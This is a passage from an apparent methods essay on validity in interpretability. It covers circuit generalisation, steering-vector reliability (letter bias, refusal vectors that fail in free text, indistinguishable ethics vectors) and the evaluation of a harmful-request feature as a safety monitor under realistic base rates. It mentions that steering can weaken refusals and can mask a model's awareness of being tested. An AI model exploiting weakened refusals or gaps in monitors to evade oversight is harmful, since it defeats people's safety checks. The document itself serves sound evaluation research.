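In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reached a much more hopeful conclusion about the Mary and John circuit. They repeated the correct name by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before the one in which John gives something away. Both names then appear twice, so a rule that removes repeated names leaves no answer. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

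The original circuit did better than the full network on these sentences, with a faithfulness of 1.29, and 2.59 when "Mary" appeared three times. These high scores were a side effect of the test and a sign that the circuit no longer described what the network does. The circuit has connections that respond to the second "John" but none that respond to a second "Mary", because the original sentences never contained one. Researchers knock out everything outside the circuit, so repeating "Mary" could not affect the answer and only "John" was suppressed.

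Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do describe the model's behavior on prompts that repeat "Mary". Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for prompts with two "Mary"s added 10 connections, and the circuit for prompts with three added 20. These additions play the same role for "Mary" that existing connections play for "John". The original's connections therefore made up 92% (110/120) of the first new circuit and 85% (110/130) of the second.

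Their first search started from the old circuit and only added to it, so it could not have identified parts that were no longer needed. They partly made up for this by repeating the original discovery procedure on the new sentences, which picked out the same heads. The extended circuits reach a faithfulness of about 0.77, so roughly a quarter of the effect is unexplained. The new sentences also keep the old story about two people and a gift, so they test repeated names much more than wording.

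Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, changed the wording of the prompts and the order of the names. Their method needs no corrupted prompt. It uses a single run to identify which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did, and along which direction in the activations the information travelled. They call the information on one connection a signal. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped circuits with similar connections and signals. The analysis therefore leaves out any mechanism behind the model's mistakes.

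In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups by which name came first, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they split into more groups, which followed the wording. One GPT-2 head copies the answer in both orders but receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, the signal marks it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but Nainani and colleagues also found that name order affects how well GPT-2 small does on their sentences.

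### How the findings fit together

| Study | What changed in the prompts | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | how often the correct name appears | heads, and connections at each word position | all heads reused; 92% and 85% overlap in connections |
| Franco and colleagues | order of names, wording | connections and their signals | groups by order in GPT-2 small, by wording in Pythia-160M |
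| Wu and colleagues | structure of agreement sentences | connections | two groups with almost no overlap |
| Méloux and colleagues | paraphrases | connections, averaged over a dataset | average Jaccard index of 0.80 |

These results mostly answer different questions. Two circuits can share all their heads but none of their connections. For example, one template might connect heads A→C and B→D while another connects A→D and B→C. Comparing signals as well makes differences even easier to find, since one connection can carry different information on different prompts. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model reused components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but often with language-specific signals.

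Reusing the same heads is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it sounds. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, describes an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components of the Mary and John circuit but had 0% faithfulness. The 92% and 85% figures are more convincing because they are based on connections and are accompanied by reasonable faithfulness.

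In the variance study, Méloux and colleagues found more overlap between circuits under paraphrasing (0.80) than under resampling (0.56). This seems to conflict directly with Wu and colleagues, who cite the study as showing dramatic changes when prompts are reworded. But Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which gave the starkest split in the other study, and they averaged over whole datasets instead of finding a circuit for each prompt. Their two overlap figures also may not be fully comparable. For one Llama model on the Mary and John task, the circuits disagreed with the network on 66% of prompts in the resampling runs and only 16% in the paraphrasing runs.

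The networks also differ, as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M show. The evidence so far best supports the view that a network often reuses attention heads across versions of a task, while the connections and the information they carry depend on the prompt. How much they depend on it varies with the task and the network.

### Defining a task by its circuit

Wu and colleagues suggest resolving this question by defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The definition has practical appeal because someone who wants to change a network's behaviour by editing a circuit needs to know which prompts use it, whatever people would call the task.

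However, the definition can be circular when it is used to defend a claim about a circuit. Suppose a team finds a "refusal circuit" on short English questions about locks and poisons, and the circuit plays no part when a user wraps the same request in a role-play. Under the new definition, refusing role-play requests is a different task, so it remains true that the circuit performs "the task". This is selection by fit in its purest form, because the definition keeps a prompt exactly when the claim holds for it, and so no prompt could count against the claim. Goldstein made a similar objection to the Rasch model, arguing that the questions which happened to fit would end up defining what the exam measured.

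The definition also needs a decision about how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) split addition problems for Gemma-2 2B into 64 kinds, according to how many digits each number had, and scored every connection's importance for each kind. Two kinds counted as equivalent if their rankings of connections by importance correlated above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 all 64 kinds formed a single group, at 0.6 there were roughly five groups, and as the threshold approached 1 every kind became its own group. A researcher could therefore report one addition task or 64 from the same data. A group can also be a chain, in which neighbouring kinds pass the threshold but the kinds at the two ends do not.

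The circularity disappears if people can tell which prompts belong to the task without running the circuit analysis. In the results from Franco and colleagues, anyone can see which name comes first by reading the sentence. The claim "GPT-2 small uses this circuit when the correct name comes first" is narrower than a claim about indirect object identification, but testing a new sentence could prove it wrong. Franco and colleagues fixed the labels for name order and wording before tracing the circuits and did not use them to form the groups, so the match between the groups and name order is real evidence. A stricter test would take the rule from ten of the 15 wordings, predict the group of each sentence in the other five, and only then trace the circuits for those sentences.

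Sun also fixed the kinds of sum in advance by counting digits, which doesn't require looking inside the network. The groups led to a further testable prediction. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, so if the network really processes them differently, its accuracy should depend on the order of the numbers. Swapping the numbers did change accuracy, by more than 20% in some cases.

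For the refusal circuit, the team could narrow its claim to "this circuit handles single English questions of under 30 words". It can test that claim on new questions and count how many real requests fit the description. If only a fifth do, the team knows that its finding does not cover the rest of its target usage, and it knows which prompts to study next. If the task is defined by its circuit instead, nobody can make that count without first tracing the circuit for a sample of real requests, and the standard method cannot process many of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit. Until someone does, a task defined this way mostly describes results already obtained, and researchers should not cite it as evidence that the circuit generalises.

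### Other language models

A circuit found in one language model may not exist in another. It is also unclear what "the same circuit" means across models. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the ninth head of a layer to do the same job in two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond: they might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights.

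Trott examined when and where heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word piece form in Pythia models of four sizes, using nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. Such heads appeared at about the same point in nearly every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the model were much less consistent. The study measured which words the heads attend to, which does not establish what they do for the model. These heads are among the simplest and most useful that a language model could learn, so more specialised ones probably vary more.

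Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the same family. A small set of heads again had a direct effect on the answer, but some did not attend to the names. A rule about which prompts share a circuit may be just as specific to one model. For example, only the order of the names matters in GPT-2 small, but grouping prompts that way would be wrong for Pythia-160M.

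## Whether a steering vector changes the intended concept and only that

Steering looks like a faster alternative to tracing a circuit. Researchers add a vector to the model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. To conclude that a "refusal" vector represents refusal, they should show that it makes a chat model refuse more often, however they measure refusal. They should also show that it leaves other things, such as general caution or skill at arithmetic, roughly unchanged.

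### Building a vector from two-option questions

The usual method is contrastive activation addition. A team collects N questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. It appends each answer to its question, runs the model on both versions, and records the activations at the answer token in one layer. The steering vector is the mean difference:

v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

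Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers, and h is the activation vector. To steer the model, the team adds λv to the activations at the same layer while the model answers a new question. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the behaviour.

Questions with two lettered options suit this method very well. If the answers are "A" and "B", the two versions of a question differ in a single token, so differences in length or wording can't affect the vector. Scoring is just as easy. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the team only needs

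m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

If steering raises m from −1 to 1, the probability of the target letter, counting only the two options, rises from 27% to 73%.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that a free-text answer, unlike a multiple-choice one, has no single token at which to record activations and no correct token to score. Researchers usually ask another language model to grade the text, but strong steering can garble the text so badly that the grader labels it as hallucination. If hallucination was the target, the nonsense would count as a success. Because of these difficulties, researchers mostly use multiple choice, which is a clear case of selection by fit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still describes the effect of steering on free text as understudied.

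### Two concepts, each measured in two ways

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out how much a score depends on the method of measurement. They asked for evidence of convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same concept agree, and of discriminant validity, which means that measures of different concepts do not agree so closely that they might be measuring the same thing. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix shows both at once by listing the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

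Suppose a team builds 100 candidate vectors from different layers and training questions. Some are meant to increase refusal, and others to make the model answer but add warnings. The team applies every vector and records its effect on refusals and on warnings, each by multiple choice and in free text. These are invented correlations across the 100 vectors:

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Warnings, multiple choice | Refusal, free text | Warnings, free text |
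|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Warnings, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Refusal, free text | 0.30 | 0.22 | (0.80) | |
| Warnings, free text | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.55 | (0.78) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure's results repeat on new items, and they are all high. The convergent correlations, between two measures of the same concept, are only 0.30 for refusal and 0.28 for warnings. The multiple-choice scores for refusal and warnings correlate at 0.70, even though these are different concepts. A vector's effect on multiple-choice questions about refusal therefore predicts its effect on multiple-choice questions about warnings far better than its effect on refusal in actual replies. The multiple-choice scores mostly reflect how well a vector shifts multiple-choice answers.

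Noise does not explain this pattern. The standard correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which raises 0.30 only to 0.35 and 0.70 to 0.79. The team would have much better evidence if the values were reversed, with 0.70 between the two measures of refusal and 0.30 between refusal and warnings on lettered questions.

A paper that tests a refusal vector only on new multiple-choice questions provides the same kind of evidence as the 0.90 correlation. The team can't compute a correlation from a single vector, but they can still compare its effects on refusal and warnings, each measured by both methods. If the vector changes only refusal, both methods should show refusal rising and warnings staying about the same.

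### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even within multiple choice, an average can hide a lot of variation. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most datasets cover a personality trait or an attitude. For each held-out question, the researchers steered the model at seven strengths, fitted a line to m, and called the line's slope steerability.

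Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the target answer less likely. These "anti-steerable" questions made up almost half of several datasets. A negative slope need not change the model's answer, because a model that strongly prefers the target can lose a little of that preference and still choose it. But if a vector makes the target answer less likely on almost half of the questions, it is hard to say that the vector controls the behaviour.

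Part of the cause was which letter marked the target answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target was A or B, and whether it was Yes or No where that applied. About half of the averaged differences therefore contain "A minus B" and the rest "B minus A", which should cancel out. Many vectors still worked better towards one option than the other. A dataset about accepting correction favoured B, one about self-awareness favoured A, and Yes was usually an easier target than No. This bias is in how much steering *changes* m, so correcting for the tendency some models already have to pick A would not remove it.

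Suppose steering raises m by 1.5 whenever the target is A and lowers it by 0.5 whenever the target is B. The average gain is 0.5, which looks good even though steering moves m the wrong way on half the questions. In the real data, the option's letter or word explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others, so other, unidentified factors probably affect the results too.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors built with a plain prompt on prompts with extra text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across datasets, steerability on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A vector that works on the original prompts will therefore usually work on changed ones, though on average somewhat less well. Transfer was weaker where the extra text had changed the model's own behaviour more, which is a problem because people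 often steer a model towards things it does not normally do. The changed prompts still ended in two options, so the results are evidence of reliability across prompts but not of agreement between methods.

### Different vectors with the same score

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used to build the vectors, using 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. The seven prompt types differed in whether they included the answer itself, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The test questions always had the same format.

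All seven prompt types raised m on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. However, the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. Vectors built from the same samples with different prompt types had cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation in the samples can't explain this, because vectors built from a few hundred samples with the *same* prompt type had a similarity above 0.99.

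If two nearly perpendicular vectors both raise the refusal score, raising the score does not show that either is the model's refusal direction. They may share a small component that causes most of the increase. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked best when the individual difference vectors from the training data pointed in roughly the same direction. A team can check this before steering, and widely scattered vectors are a reason to doubt that the behaviour has a single direction.

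In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) identified one such component. They used NormBank, a dataset in which an action is taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. They built each vector with the answer letter A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that increases "expected" should now promote whichever letter means expected, while a vector that encodes the letter will still promote C.

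| What A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The values are changes in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative, averaged over four models and adjusted for the effect of random vectors. Under the original assignment, steering toward the letter and steering toward the meaning predict the same result. Under every other assignment, the vectors followed the old letter more than the meaning, and in two cases they pushed slightly away from the intended meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter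 effect.

These vectors came from a single assignment of letters, the mistake that Tan and colleagues had tried to avoid by randomising. The result also doesn't hold on every dataset. On one about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. On another about whether one sentence implies another, three of the models followed the letter and Qwen followed the meaning. Researchers therefore can't assume either outcome, but they can easily test for it by reassigning the letters, which requires no new vector or grader.

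### Multiple choice compared with free text

Gao and colleagues also took published vectors for three behaviours and measured their effect on free text from two Llama-2 chat models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) did something similar with new vectors in four models. Raj used one set of questions to choose each vector's layer and strength, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks, and kept both settings fixed in all later tests.

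On new multiple-choice questions, Raj's vectors moved the probability of the answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, almost the same as the 12.5 points on the questions used for selection. Random vectors of the same length had hardly any effect, and neither did vectors built with shuffled labels or random vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as Raj's did. The effect is therefore reproducible and depends on the labels used to build the vectors.

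In free text the results were less consistent:

| Behaviour | Gao and colleagues, multiple choice | Gao and colleagues, change in free-text score | Raj, free-text score when steered away / unsteered / steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | slightly down | +1.11 | 1.35 / 2.29 / 2.77 |
| Refusal | strongly up | −0.13 (no clear change) | 2.25 / 2.62 / 2.51 |
| Hallucination | up | +1.60 | 2.08 / 1.86 / 2.08 |

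The failure that matters most for a safety team is with the refusal vectors. Gao and colleagues' vectors raised refusal on multiple-choice questions, but neither their study nor Raj's found that steering towards refusal made models refuse more in free text. Raj's vectors could still make models refuse less. Multiple-choice tests don't always overstate a vector's effect, though. Gao and colleagues' sycophancy vectors looked useless on multiple-choice questions but made the models' replies clearly more sycophantic.

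The two studies got different results for hallucination. Raj's hallucination scores rose whether the vector was added or subtracted, as expected if any disturbance makes a model less accurate. Gao and colleagues found a clear rise when they added theirs. The studies share only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they chose steering strengths differently, so Raj's limit on how much accuracy a model could lose may have ruled out the strengths that work. Gao and colleagues' grading is more trustworthy here, because their panel of language models correlated 0.93 with human scores on 180 replies. Raj did not check the grader against people and had only 24 prompts per behaviour.

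*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also reports that vectors for personality traits had little visible effect on open-ended answers. It suggests that personality may show only subtly in such answers, or that a scenario such as customer support may override the vector. Either would limit what we can infer from a questionnaire score about the model's ordinary replies. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) argued that multiple-choice metrics fail to capture the effects of steering on open-ended text, though it acknowledged that its own procedure only partly simulated such text.

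### Vectors built from free text

Researchers can drop the lettered questions and grade the text a steered model writes instead. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing traits from two models' own replies. For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in some replies and avoid it in others, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations over all the words. A language model then graded the steered text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

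Steering worked well in both models for traits such as bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions. Traits such as rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the worst in both. The researchers suggest that steering works best for traits that models often show anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. These were best-case results, because the researchers tested each vector with the same kind of prompt and the same grader they had used to choose its layer and strength.

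They then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became much stronger. This second test also used a different grader and scale, so the grading may explain some of the change. Combining vectors caused a clearer loss. With two at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the combination method. With four, most methods produced no net sign of the requested traits. Using free text removes the problem of letters but does not guarantee that a vector works on a different writing task or alongside other vectors.

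### The competing-target test

None of the controls so far can distinguish a vector for a concept from a vector for something broader. Suppose a vector built to produce Kantian moral reasoning makes a model more inclined to apply *any* ethical theory. It will still raise the Kantian score more than a random vector does, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, designed a test for this problem and cite Campbell and Fiske as its basis. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Both came from the same dilemmas by the same procedure. They then graded every free-text answer for both theories on a scale from 0 to 1. If Y_K is the Kantian score and v_K and v_U are the two vectors,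 the Kantian vector's specificity is

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

The utilitarian vector gets a matching figure, and the test reports the average of the two.

Suppose a model's Kantian score is 0.30 without steering, 0.50 with the Kantian vector, and 0.48 with the utilitarian vector. The Kantian vector's specificity is then only 0.02, and most of the gain must come from something the two vectors share. Comparing it with a random vector could not have revealed this, because a random vector lacks whatever they share.

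Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.083, would be too small to be useful. They used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect an effect. They tried six combinations of strength and construction method in each of three models, and specificity fell below the limit in all 18, with upper confidence bounds of about 0.05 or less. Telling the models which theory to apply produced differences between 0.74 and 0.98, so the models and the grader could distinguish the theories. At the higher strength, between 5% and 31% of the answers under the two vectors were identical word for word, a comparison that doesn't depend on a grader.

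The vectors' geometry explains much of this. We can write them as v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that separates them. Only 5% to 8% of the squared length was in d, and s pointed in much the same direction as a vector for the instruction to apply some ethical framework without naming one.

In the main experiment, the vectors' strength was at most half the size of the activation difference they came from, and none of them had a useful effect on the new dilemmas. To check whether the vectors had been too weak for a fair test, Xu and Sun repeated it at the full size and at twice that size. The pairs still achieved no more than about a sixth of the separation that instructions produced. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, passed at twice the size, so vectors of this kind can pass the test. One weakness remains, which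 is that two graders agreed poorly on individual Kantian scores, although they reached the same verdict on every configuration they both graded.

Raj's results also bear on discriminant validity. Steering towards one of seven behaviours changed the multiple-choice score for another by an average of 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the layer. These small changes are reassuring, but behaviours such as hallucination and coordination with other AIs are not close rivals, so a vector can pass this test more easily than a comparison between two ethical theories. The effects on ability were larger. When the loss on the three protected benchmarks was limited to three points, accuracy on a set of school maths problems that the limit did not cover fell by an average of ten points. Each test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

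### Detecting a concept and changing it

A direction can carry information about a behaviour without affecting it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how models sometimes switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation before the model kept its answer from the average before it switched. They then removed the resulting direction from the activations at every layer, rather than adding it, and counted how often the model still switched.

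| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches to a wrong answer, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted better than chance whether the model would give way, but removing them had a clear effect only in the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a direction predicts its causal role and that statistical significance does not. The second claim has better support, because an AUROC can be reliably above 0.5 for a direction that the model hardly uses. The first rests on three directions, each from a different model, and the interval for the smallest model includes a fall as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

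Even if removing the direction stops the model from giving in to mistaken users, researchers still need a discriminant test. The model may now ignore all objections, and so keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. In that case, the researchers would have removed its openness to correction in general, not just its tendency to give in to mistaken users.

SAE features have a similar gap between detection and control. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each SAE an interpretability score and a steering score. The interpretability score comes from the detection test for feature descriptions. For the steering score, a language model grades steered replies on whether they contain the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,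 so a feature that puts the concept into every reply still scores zero if the replies don't follow the instruction.

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank agreement between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. When the researchers kept only features that strongly changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved but the agreement fell to about zero. The selection itself could explain part of that fall, since SAEs may differ less from each other once their weak features are removed. But even 0.298 is too low to justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

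A feature's label may not predict the effect of steering with it. Labels drawn from top examples describe the inputs that activate a feature, while the effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model uses that feature. For example, a feature that fires on the word "refuse" might help the model follow a story about a refusal without making the model refuse.

### Whether it is enough that steering works

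Many people who use steering vectors would say that these tests are too strict. A company that wants formal replies doesn't care whether its vector represents formality alone or a mixture of formality and long sentences, as long as the replies are formal and the customers are happy.

This is a good defence of a company's practical claims, such as "at this strength, the vector makes our model's replies to customers more formal and lowers accuracy by at most three points". A shared component is harmless here unless it changes something the company cares about. But multiple-choice results are less relevant to these claims, because the model doesn't reply to customers with single letters. The company has to test the vector on the kind of replies it will send, including replies to long or unusual messages.

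A steering vector's purpose also determines whether a good average is enough. A vector that makes a third of replies slightly less formal does little harm, but if a vector makes a model less likely to refuse a third of dangerous requests, attackers will look for requests of that kind.

Some uses require a steering vector to be specific to its concept. If a Kantian vector and a utilitarian vector produce nearly the same answer, a user who asked for Kantian advice has not received it. Comparing the Kantian vector only with an unsteered model would miss this failure.

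The defence does not extend to claims about what the model represents. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) offers practical advice on which steering method performs best, but urges caution about associating high-level behaviours with a direction. A vector can reliably increase sycophancy in replies even if the model has no single variable for sycophancy, just as a drug can reduce anxiety without acting on a single "anxiety" variable in the brain.

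It also doesn't cover steering as a way of measuring something else. Xu and Sun mention researchers who use a vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, in order to see how the model would behave in deployment. These researchers can't check the result against the model's behaviour in deployment, since that is what they want to find out. If the vector also makes the model more cautious, the model will look safer in the test than it is in use, and the steered replies may not reveal the mistake.

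## What evidence would show that a feature tracks a concept in real usage

Unlike researchers who steer a model to predict its behaviour in deployment, the company with the "harmful request" feature can check its claim directly, because the claim is about real users' messages, some of which the company can read. So far, its team has tested the feature only on short English questions it wrote itself.

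*False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that testing a probe on new prompts from the same source as its training data can be badly misleading. It examined probes that detect malicious prompts. Their accuracy on new prompts from the same source was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset, but it fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

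### Writing the claim down

Before running any test, the team should write down what it means to show. For the "harmful request" feature, that could be:

- Concept: a harmful request asks for help that would make it easier to injure people, steal from them or break into their property or computers. A request inside a story counts if the answer would also work outside the story.
- Target usage: every message that people send to the assistant through the company's app from March to May 2026, in any language.
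- Detector: the feature's highest activation on any token of the message, with a threshold that the team chose on other data.
- Pass mark: the detector catches at least 70% of harmful requests overall, and at least half in every common format.

People will disagree with parts of this definition, such as the rule about stories. But they can now say which parts, and the team can't quietly change the definition when the feature fires on a crime novel.

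The argument then follows Kane's chain of inferences. Each step needs a warrant, the assumption that makes the step reasonable, and a possible result that would lead the team to reject the step.

| Step | Warrant | Evidence | Result that would defeat it | Claim that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from an activation to a right or wrong verdict on one message | Labels follow the written definition | Two reviewers label each message without seeing the activation | Reviewers often disagree | The feature agrees with one reviewer's labels |
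| Generalisation: from the tested prompts to others of the same kind | The prompts are a fair and large enough sample of that kind | New prompts by other writers, from other templates | The score falls on the new prompts | The feature fires on these 200 prompts |
| Extrapolation: from that kind to target usage | The tests cover target usage, and harm explains the scores | A random sample of messages, a log of exclusions, harm crossed with format, tests of rival concepts | The feature misses a common format or fires on harmless talk of crime | The feature works in the formats where it passed |
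| Decision: from error rates to a use | The benefits outweigh the costs at the real rate of harm | Precision, workload, comparison with simpler detectors | Reviewers can't keep up, or a keyword list does as well | The feature separates the two kinds of message but makes a poor monitor |

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that uncertainty about a warrant carries over to the conclusion. If the labels are bad, the argument fails even with a perfect random sample.

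Harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of labelling errors can make a feature seem much less sensitive than it is. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers recognise every harmful message but mislabel 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, they will label 1,000 harmful messages correctly and 999 harmless ones wrongly. A feature that catches 90% of the truly harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones will then flag about 910 of the 1,999 messages labelled harmful, so its sensitivity will appear to be 46% instead of 90%. The team can fix most of this error by having another reviewer recheck every "harmful" label, whether or not the feature fired on the message.

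### From 98.9% precision to 2.4%

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and r the share of all messages that are harmful, then

precision = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

Test sets are often half harmful, so r is 0.5, while in real traffic it may be 0.001:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Harmful messages flagged | False alarms | Precision |
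|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated test, s = 90%, f = 1% | 500 | 500 | 450 | 5 | 98.9% |
| Real traffic, s = 90%, f = 1% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Real traffic, s = 50%, f = 2% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 500 | 19,980 | 2.4% |

Precision falls from 98.9% to 8.3% even if the feature works exactly as well on real messages as on the test. This drop follows from arithmetic alone, so a team can predict it from a rough guess at r. Precision drops further, to 2.4%, because the feature does worse on real messages, which the team can discover only by testing it on them.

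If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a feature with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the messages it flags to be harmful. A test with 200 harmless prompts is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the feature flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% (zero errors in n trials gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n), in which case fewer than 6% of the messages flagged in real traffic would be harmful. Establishing a rate of 0.09% would take roughly 3,300 harmless messages with no false positives.

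Whether 8.3% is too low depends on what happens to the flagged messages. If people read all 10,890 at a minute each, they need about 180 hours. If the feature only decides which messages go to a slower and more accurate detector, 8.3% may be excellent, because that detector has to examine only about 1% of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that pairing probes with a prompted language model in this way gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

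But it is easy to overestimate how much a slower detector would help. Suppose it flags 95% of harmful messages and normally flags 2% of harmless ones. If those rates held for the 10,890 messages the feature flagged, precision would rise to 81%. But the harmless messages in that group are probably harder to classify than average, and if the slower detector flags 20% of them, precision would be only 30%.

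### Sampling something rare

Harmful messages are so rare that a random sample of the target usage must be very large to measure sensitivity precisely. Labeling 10,000 random messages would turn up only about ten harmful ones. If the feature detected nine of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

A better plan is to sample some groups of messages more heavily than others, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the last row of the table, the feature flags 20,480 messages in a million and misses 500 harmful ones. The team also needs a detector that works differently from the feature, such as a language model that reads the text, to sort the messages the feature did *not* flag. Suppose this detector marks 2% of them as suspicious, including 400 of the 500 misses.

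| Group | Messages | Harmful | Team labels | Harmful messages it expects to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the feature | 20,480 | 500 | 1,000 | 24 |
| Suspicious to the other detector only | 19,590 | 400 | 2,000 | 41 |
| Neither | 959,930 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 or 1 |

If the team finds no harmful messages in its sample of the last group, up to 0.06% of that group, or 576 messages, could still be harmful. If we ignore sampling error in the other two groups, sensitivity is between 34% (500/1,476) and 56% (500/900). That range is wide after 8,000 labels, but it rules out both the 90% from the curated test and the 70% pass mark.

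Most of the uncertainty comes from harmful messages that neither detector flags. Another SAE feature would be a poor choice for the second detector because it might miss the same messages as the first. User reports, or accounts that the company closed for other reasons, are more likely to reveal harmful messages that the first detector missed.

### The log of excluded messages

The team will be unable to use some messages, which may be too long for its software, contain an image, or be in a language no reviewer reads. It should record how many messages it excluded, why, and, wherever possible, how the feature activated on them.

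If a team can't get a result for every prompt in its sample, it can still report upper and lower bounds on the feature's sensitivity. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the team drops 150 of them as too long. The feature catches 765 of the other 850, or 90%. Over all 1,000, it would catch between 765 and 915, so its sensitivity is between 76.5% and 91.5%.

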